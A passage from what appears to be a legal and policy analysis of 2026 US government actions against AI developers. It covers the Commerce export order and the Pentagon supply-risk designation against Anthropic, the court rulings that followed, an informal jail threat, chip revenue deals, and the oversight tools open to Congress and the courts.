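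Lutnick could act in an afternoon because Congress had written the is-informed letter into the 2018 Act. The episode is good evidence for giving an official emergency powers in advance, but weaker evidence that a president needs no new law, because Lutnick had to stretch the Act to cover people using a chatbot.

Export law was also poorly suited to the purpose. It let Commerce keep the models from foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. If the company had been able to check citizenship reliably, it could have kept Fable 5 running in the United States, where American criminals could have tried the same jailbreak. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on nationality. The next order of this kind may therefore leave a dangerous model available to more than 300 million people.

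Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order. Knowing this may persuade more developers to share models before release, but Anthropic had shared its model and received the letter anyway. Axios reported that OpenAI described its limited release of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step and complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. Foreign businesses could suddenly lose a tool they depend on, and HSF Kramer advises them to make contingency plans.

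Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

American aviation law shows that such a process can be fast. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must decide within five days. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had an outside decision by 19 June, a week before Commerce let the first customers regain access.

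## What courts can check

No judge ruled on the June export order, because Congress has barred most such suits and Anthropic chose to negotiate. Two federal courts have ruled on the Pentagon's earlier attempt to exclude the company as a security risk, and they disagreed. Those courts had formal decisions to review. When officials only make threats, courts have intervened mainly to protect free speech.

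### When a threat becomes coercion

Rhode Island created a commission in 1956 to protect young people from obscene books. The commission sent a wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices listing publications it considered objectionable. In the notices, the commission thanked the firm for its cooperation and pointed out that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but Silverstein stopped selling the books.

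Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional. The justices looked at how the notices worked in practice, not at the commission's formal powers. They concluded that the state was suppressing books that no court had found obscene.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. Her department was investigating insurance policies sold under the NRA's name, some of which broke state law. According to the NRA, after a school shooting in 2018 she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

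The Court unanimously let the NRA's suit proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's wording, tone and power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Vullo could not defend herself by showing that some of the insurance was illegal, because an official may not use a valid charge as leverage against someone's opinions. But in 2025 an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim for damages, ruling that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable.

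In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing (the right to bring a case). Each plaintiff had to link a particular official's pressure to a platform's decision to restrict that plaintiff's own speech, and show that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had begun restricting such posts before many of their contacts with officials, so the plaintiffs couldn't show that officials were the cause. The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

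If an official tells a developer to delay a model because it is good at hacking hospitals, these cases offer the developer little help. The official is trying to prevent a dangerous act rather than silence an opinion. The developer could argue that a model's answers are expression, but that would be a weak response to a worry about hacking. A company that has publicly criticised the government has a better claim, because it can argue that officials are punishing it for the criticism. Anthropic made this argument against the Pentagon.

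### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what went wrong in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides dispute few of the facts.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for how AI would change surveillance. The restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military was using Claude.

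At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating the company as essential rather than too dangerous to use.

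Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has considered whether it would have worked. The Act's regulations let a supplier reject a government order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon might have answered that a supplier can't use its terms to defeat the purpose of the Act. If Hegseth had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, he would also have had to show that the Act lets the government make a company create a new product.

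Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

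The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page memo on the risk on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. It filed both challenges on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company the government excludes under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the designation under the older law in Lin's court in San Francisco.

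| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Supplier's chance to respond beforehand | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which an agency can postpone if the matter is urgent |
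| Must the agency rule out milder measures? | Yes | Yes |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the designation | 8 April: the court declines to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In granting the March injunction, Lin wrote that the Pentagon could "just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. She called the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

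The D.C. Circuit weighed the interests differently two weeks later. It balanced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It left the designation in force but agreed to hear the case quickly.

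### The government's case

The government first argued that it can choose its own suppliers. Lin agreed, and neither of her rulings required the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The government also argued that the dispute was about contract terms, not speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

The risk was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude to reflect the company's moral views. Nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, so the Pentagon said it had to trust the supplier. It no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The government argued that predicting such risks was its own area of expertise, where judges should defer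 to it most.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to prefer another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write its payroll software.

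### Lin's ruling on retaliation and process

To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Lin found that Anthropic met all three requirements. Amodei had taken part in a public debate about military AI, and the government did not dispute that its measures could deter others. The evidence of motive included Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic had shown "arrogance" and Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place throughout its work with the Pentagon, and the Pentagon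 had cleared the company for top-secret work during that time.

The government could not show that it would have acted the same way without the criticism. Lin thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act and Michael's friendly email were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. So were the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model. The Pentagon offered no evidence to explain the contradiction, though a sceptic could argue that a government may need a supplier it distrusts.

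Anthropic also argued that the Fifth Amendment entitled it to a hearing before the government blacklisted it. Courts require some process when the government both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer, because the Pentagon had no urgent need to act first.

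An answer from Anthropic might have made a difference. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. The government then dropped that claim and relied on the risk of hidden flaws in a future model. Lin noted that this risk was no greater with Anthropic than with any other AI supplier.

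Lin found three further problems under the older procurement law:

- Congress was concerned about covert sabotage by adversaries, and a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't a saboteur.
- Hegseth wrote that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the law requires.
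- Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was bargaining with the company.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case, since the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked that authority. She blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process. The ruling therefore limits a president's reasons and procedures for cutting off a supplier more than his power to do so.

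### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a risk that the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Clearinghouse reports that the majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology and found that he had not violated the 2018 law or the Constitution.

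The majority had signalled this view at the hearing in May. Katsas said a model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson criticized Hegseth that day and dissented in September.

Differences between the statutes may explain some of the courts' disagreement. Anthropic fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary", and the 2018 law lets an agency, in urgent cases, act before hearing from the supplier. But the wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Both had to decide whether Hegseth had retaliated against the company for its speech. Lin looked closely at his motives, while the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to his judgement about security.

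The government's claim of urgency is the hardest part of its case to accept. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using a product that he said endangered it, so he could probably have given Anthropic 30 days to respond. In August the D.C. Circuit had itself held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labelling it a Chinese military company.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably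 agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

By the start of December, Anthropic had therefore won under one law and lost under the other. Most federal agencies can't enforce Trump's ban, and military contractors can use Claude in work that isn't for the Pentagon. But the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

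### Why most threats never reach a judge

Anthropic could sue because Hegseth put his decision in writing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can normally review only a final action, which completes an agency's decision and has legal consequences. Lin held that Hegseth's post on X met this test because it announced an immediate ban in unqualified terms. If he had phoned large contractors and said he would be disappointed to see them working with Anthropic, the company might have lost the same business without having a decision to challenge.

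A company can sometimes challenge a threat directly under the First Amendment, but it has to prove what the official said and why. After *Murthy*, someone who claims to have been harmed by a threat made to another company must also show that the threat caused the harm. That is difficult when the conversation was private and the threatened company says it made its own choice.

Companies that officials threaten often have good reasons not to sue. In *Bantam Books* the wholesaler complied, but the publishers sued. Lloyd's and two other insurance companies settled with Vullo's department, but the NRA sued. In *Murthy* the plaintiffs were users and states, not the platforms. Each company had to keep dealing with the officials, and the speech at stake was mostly someone else's.

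AI companies depend on the government at least as much, and a lawsuit may lose them more in goodwill than they win in damages. A company that officials have only begun to threaten still has a relationship with the government to protect. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March but not the Commerce Department in June. It had less to lose in March because the president had already announced that the government would never do business with it again.

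Even a company that wins in court may lose business before the ruling. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and a court can't remove that fear by cancelling an order.

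### Selective and vindictive prosecution

If prosecutors carried out Trump's threat of criminal consequences, Anthropic could contest the charge itself. It would often have a good defence if none of its employees had intended a crime. It could also argue that prosecutors had singled it out for an improper reason, but this argument rarely succeeds.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles showed that all 24 crack cases their public defender's office had closed in 1991 involved black defendants. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough even to see the prosecutors' files. Defendants first need some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people of another race and had a discriminatory purpose. To have the charges dismissed, they need clear evidence of both.

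The same approach applies when a defendant says that prosecutors chose him for his opinions. David Wayte wrote to the president and other officials that he would not register for the military draft. Hundreds of thousands of men had failed to register, but the government prosecuted only a few outspoken ones. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Court upheld the policy because officials had prosecuted men who came to their attention and then refused another chance to register. Wayte could not show that officials had charged him because of his protest.

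An AI company would have trouble finding a similar company that prosecutors didn't charge, because there are few frontier developers and their accidents differ. Anthropic might be able to point to OpenAI, since both companies' models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. If prosecutors charged only Anthropic, it could ask why, but they might answer that the number of break-ins, the damage or the earlier warnings were different, and judges usually accept such explanations.

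Vindictive prosecution means charging someone to punish them for using a legal right, such as the right to sue the government. Courts sometimes presume vindictiveness when prosecutors bring a more serious charge after a defendant has appealed. When the charging decision comes before trial, the defendant usually has to prove under *United States v. Goodwin* (1982) that the prosecutor actually meant to retaliate, and prosecutors seldom put that motive in writing.

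Officials' public statements can make it easier for a defendant to show that a prosecution is retaliatory. In October 2025 a federal judge in Tennessee found a "realistic likelihood" that prosecutors had charged Kilmar Abrego Garcia because he had sued over his wrongful deportation. The judge relied partly on a senior Justice Department official's television interview, and let Abrego Garcia seek more evidence. If prosecutors charged Anthropic, Trump's posts about the company would probably help its lawyers similarly, but the lawyers would still have to connect his words to the prosecutors' decision.

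A judge can't dismiss a charge that prosecutors never bring, but a company may still spend months wondering whether an indictment is coming and change its plans to avoid one. Courts also almost never order prosecutors to charge someone, so an official who quietly spares a friendly developer faces even less risk of review than one who threatens a critic.

### The position of a company fined under a statute

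A developer accused by California's attorney general of ignoring its own safety framework is in a much better position. It could have read the rule and the maximum fine in SB 53 beforehand, and it can defend itself in court and appeal if it loses.

Anthropic had three days to respond to Hegseth's ultimatum and learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. It estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin suspended them within four weeks, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the other half of the case.

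A statute still leaves discretion over enforcement. California's attorney general could sue a company he dislikes and ignore a similar violation by another. The company he sued would find selective enforcement about as hard to prove as a criminal defendant does, but it could still defend itself by showing that it had followed its framework.

The two procurement laws are also statutes, with written standards and routes to court. Lin could hold Hegseth to the older law because Congress had defined the risk and told him what to consider. The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that such safeguards may limit officials much less when judges defer to them on national security. A law that let officials block dangerous AI models could have the same problem. Congress could reduce it by giving developers a quick outside review like the one airlines get, as long as officials had to show the developer their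 evidence.

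## What Congress and the public can see

In an interview broadcast by CBS on 8 November 2026, Trump described a threat that no court had reviewed. He said his administration had heard that somebody was "doing something bad with AI". *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We called them very strongly and said, get ready to go to jail." According to Trump, the caller told the person to go home and kiss his wife and children good night, because he would be going to jail in the morning.

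Trump did not name the executive he said had been threatened with jail, but when the interviewer asked whether the person led a major AI company, he replied, "One of the big ones." EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026) reports that Trump doubted the person had acted maliciously but accepted that it was possible. Yildirim's *Trump Claims His Administration Threatened to Jail AI Executive* (2026) quotes him as saying that the executive "totally changed everything" after the warning. Trump told the story to show that the Justice Department can manage the risks of AI.

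If the story is true, one phone call stopped something dangerous without a trial or a new law. But Trump left out almost everything that a listener would need to judge it:

- *The person.* He named neither the executive nor the company. Some commentators tried to identify the man from the mention of a wife and children, but this is guesswork.
- *The conduct.* "Something bad with AI" could mean anything from selling secrets to running a careless test.
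- *The caller.* Trump said "we", which could mean the White House, the FBI or a prosecutor. He also didn't say when the call took place.
- *The law.* He mentioned no offence that the executive might have committed.
- *The result.* He didn't say what the executive changed, or whether anyone opened an investigation.

The Justice Department had announced its AI task force three days earlier but did not connect the task force to this story. In September, Trump had claimed that he stopped Amodei from doing bad things. Yildirim notes that it is unclear whether Trump meant the same incident.

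### The four questions and the jail warning

A president can't jail anyone overnight on his own authority. Police need probable cause to make an arrest, and a judge must normally review a warrantless arrest within 48 hours. If officials could have arrested the executive the next morning, an agent had probably written down the suspected crime and the evidence for it, but if they were bluffing, there may be no paperwork.

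Accountability suffers whether or not the executive committed a crime. If he committed a serious one, he avoided a trial by changing course, and anyone he harmed never heard his explanation. Prosecutors sometimes spare companies that fix their mistakes, but when they do so through a deferred prosecution agreement, they file it in court with a statement of the facts. If he committed no crime, officials used the threat of prison to make him give up something lawful, and nobody has asked them to justify it.

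Other companies cannot learn from the story what they must avoid. A public prosecution warns a whole industry about a particular kind of conduct, but this warning reached one man, so other executives now know only that they might get a similar call.

The executive had one evening to decide and no formal government decision to appeal against, though he could have phoned his lawyer, waited for the police and fought the charge. Outsiders know about the call only because Trump chose to mention it, and officials can later exaggerate threats they made in secret. Voters heard about it five days after the midterm elections, too late to take it into account.

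### Records, and calls that leave none

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can withhold nine kinds of information, including trade secrets and records whose release would interfere with an investigation. The Act covers the FBI and the Justice Department but not the president's closest advisers, so a journalist's chances of getting records depend partly on which office acted. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump's current term will be January 2034.

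FOIA entitles people only to records that already exist. When Henry Kissinger worked at the White House and the State Department, his secretaries transcribed his phone calls, and he later gave the transcripts to the Library of Congress. Journalists asked for them, but in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) the Supreme Court held that the State Department did not have to get its transcripts back and that FOIA did not cover the White House ones. The transcripts became public decades later, which was possible only because the calls had been written down. Federal rules tell agencies to document important decisions that officials reach by phone, but if an official ignores those rules, there is no record for a requester to obtain.

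An inspector general, who investigates waste and abuse inside an agency, can question the agency's staff about an unrecorded call. But most inspectors general can't compel people outside the government to testify, and the White House has no inspector general. A president can also dismiss them. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

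### The House letter about the export order

The June export order against Anthropic was easier to investigate because Commerce had put it in writing. Reuters saw a copy three days after Lutnick sent it and drew on it for *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). CyberScoop (2026) reported that members of Congress reacted with scepticism and caution.

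On 18 June, Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they said the order appeared to be "a significant new application" of export controls. They asked about the department's legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria, according to Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

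Lutnick doesn't appear to have published a reply, though he may have sent one privately. Some of the information came out in other ways. Bloomberg had already published the order, which cited its legal grounds. Kessler answered the question about the review process in his July testimony, which S&P Global reported. But the department does not seem to have released the risk evaluation he mentioned, or any criteria for the next order.

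A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force. In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that members can't demand information from the executive branch unless a committee or a whole chamber authorises them to. Agencies often answer anyway because they want members' goodwill and their votes on the budget.

The Export Control Reform Act gives some members of Congress a stronger right to information. Commerce must give export information to a committee that oversees the subject if its chair or senior minority member asks. That information can include company secrets that the public could not get through FOIA. No comparable law gives members a right to information about a phone call about jail, and they did not know there was a call to ask about until Trump spoke.

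### Subpoenas and money

A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, which order people to produce documents or testify. Testimony is the best tool for investigating an unrecorded call, because witnesses under oath must say what they remember. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can investigate only subjects on which it could legislate, and that the Justice Department's use of its powers is one of them. The case arose from a Senate investigation into an attorney general accused of failing to prosecute powerful people.

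A congressional committee could start by subpoenaing company executives. An executive who wouldn't volunteer what he knows, for fear of angering the president, could then testify and say he had no choice. If he refused to answer to avoid incriminating himself, the committee could vote by a two-thirds majority to seek a court order giving him immunity, which would stop prosecutors from using his testimony against him. But immunity can make it harder to convict a witness later. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

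Officials are harder to question. A president can claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice, although the claim is weak when the conversation was with someone outside the government. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, sued when he didn't appear, and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

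Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money for a particular purpose. Since 2014 it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that defendants who had fully complied with those state laws could use the ban to stop their prosecutions. Congress could similarly forbid Commerce to spend money on an export order against an AI developer unless it sent a committee its reasons within, say, seven days. Such a rule would work less well against informal threats, because a phone call costs almost nothing and won't show up in spending records.

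### Favours and the 15 per cent arrangement

Officials who can punish a company can also trade favours with it. A threatened company may complain, but both sides of a deal usually have a reason to keep quiet. Competitors and the public lose from such a deal, and they may never see its terms.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, though Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export rules. Commerce began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. Nvidia told investors that it might sell $2–5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political obstacles eased. The government's share would have been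 $300–750 million.

The arrangement had no clear legal basis. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the Commerce Department to charge a fee for considering a licence application. A payment that an official asks for before granting a licence looks very much like a fee, though the government could argue that the companies volunteered to pay and that nobody has a right to a licence. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it depended on the value of their cargo and not on the services they used, and a share of revenue has the same defect.

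Nvidia could have brought that challenge, but it wanted the licences. The White House press secretary said that the legality and mechanics of the arrangement were "still being ironed out". Later that month, Nvidia disclosed in its quarterly report that officials expected 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. Investors therefore learned about the deal's uncertain status from securities filings, which journalists and Congress can also read when a company has sold shares to the public.

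Nvidia sold few H20s under the arrangement, partly because China discouraged its companies from buying them. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25 per cent. A month later he turned this into a published tariff under a 1962 trade law. Taiwanese factories make the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government can charge the 25 per cent when they enter the United States. In late February 2026 Nvidia said it had licences to sell small amounts but had not yet earned revenue from them.

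A tariff on imports formally avoids the ban on taxing exports. An exporter could still argue that it is in effect an export tax, because chips that stay in American data centres are exempt. The government's share had gone up, but anyone could now read the terms, and an importer could challenge them in court.

The payments also make the security decision harder to assess. A payment to the US Treasury does not make a sale safer if the chip would help China's military, and the government has little reason to require a licence for a harmless chip. Officials have argued that selling some chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may be right, but that would justify the sale without a payment.

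Sometimes a threat comes before the deal. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Fifteen days later Intel agreed to give the government a stake of almost 10 per cent, which the government paid for mostly with grants it had already awarded the company. Trump told reporters that Tan had walked in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the United States $10 billion. Tan kept his job. Intel published the deal's terms, but nobody outside the meetings can say how much the demand for his resignation influenced them.

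### A new majority in January 2027

Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in the midterms, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees and control their subpoenas. They could put Lutnick under oath and ask him the questions left unanswered in June, ask each large AI company whether one of its leaders received the call, and request the audits that companies promise under the Accord. The Senate could also refuse to confirm nominees who won't commit to answering such questions.

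The new majority will have less power to change the law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Trump said in the CBS interview that he would work with Democrats on AI safety and didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the country behind China. Spending bills may offer a quicker route, because the government needs them to stay open, but he can veto those too.

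Democrats will also have a political reason to focus on Trump's conduct and neglect the AI executive's. If the story is true, the head of a large AI company may have done something that officials thought deserved a prison sentence, and the public has as much reason to know about that as about the call. If the details involved secrets or a continuing investigation, a committee could hear them in private and then publish what it safely could.

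The table applies the four questions to five instruments, using the jail warning, the June export letter and California's SB 53 as examples.

| Instrument | Was the standard known beforehand? | Who decided, and under what authority? | Could the company contest it? | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal threat (the jail warning) | No. Trump described the conduct only as "something bad with AI" | Unknown caller; no law named | Only by refusing and waiting for a charge | Only because Trump mentioned it |
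| Export letter (June 2026) | No. Commerce had published no threshold for a dangerous model | Lutnick, under export law, though its reach is disputed | Barely. Appeal within Commerce; Congress has barred most lawsuits | Yes, but only because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained the letter |
| Prosecution | Yes, in a statute, though courts have rarely applied those statutes to AI agents | A named prosecutor, under criminal law; a court decides guilt | Yes, at trial and on appeal | Charges and trials, yes; investigations and decisions not to charge, usually no |
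| The Accord | Partly. The text is public, but each company sets its own standards | The companies and the president, by agreement; no statute | It can refuse to sign or can leave, but has no formal appeal | The text, yes; audit results, only if a company releases them |
| State statute (SB 53) | Yes, though each developer writes its own safety framework | The legislature set the duties; the attorney general enforces them | Yes, in court before it owes a fine | Frameworks and lawsuits, yes; individual incident reports, usually no |

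## Whether executive action adds to AI law or replaces it

In June 2026 Anthropic had to obey both Lutnick's export letter and California's SB 53, so executive action and AI-specific statutes can apply at the same time. But since January 2025 the Trump administration has withdrawn federal rules on AI and challenged a state law in court, so some duties of AI companies have ended and others never took effect.

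### Order 14110 and the reports it required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training runs, the security of their model weights and their safety test results (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). An order can't normally bind a company, but Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (Roll Call, *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, 2023), which lets the government demand information from industry.

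The Commerce Department was to decide which models and computing clusters the reporting duty covered, and interim thresholds applied until it did, according to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. Covington & Burling report that the department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developers. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The rule would have required developers to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including their plans for the next six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

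Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. That ended the reporting requirement. The quarterly reports had never begun because Commerce hadn't finished its rule. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately agreed to give government scientists access to their new models, but the Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements did not cover other frontier developers. The companies' survey answers were confidential, so it is hard to judge how much the government lost.

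In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce another federal rule, on exports, that Biden's administration had issued in its last week. Companies were due to comply two days later. The rule would have limited chip sales to most countries and required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. It would not have stopped foreigners from using a model over the internet, but it would have given Commerce a published threshold for controlling models, which Commerce lacked when it wrote to Anthropic a year later.

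### The Senate's vote on state laws

State laws mattered more as federal rules disappeared. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to techyes' *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*, Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names and likenesses. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

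Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that several AI safety bills followed the vote. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition to limiting state laws, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had lost. House leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn but also failed, so neither attempt changed any company's legal duties.

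### Why an order cannot displace a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal statutes and treaties superior to state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. Courts also find preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. A federal agency can preempt state law with a regulation, but only within the powers Congress gave it.

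A president's instruction has no such force without a statute, a treaty or a constitutional power behind it. In 2005, George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an International Court of Justice ruling that the United States had violated the treaty rights of Mexican prisoners on death row. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that Bush's memorandum could not override the state's rules on criminal appeals. The Court used Jackson's three groups from the steel case and found no act of Congress that supported the president.

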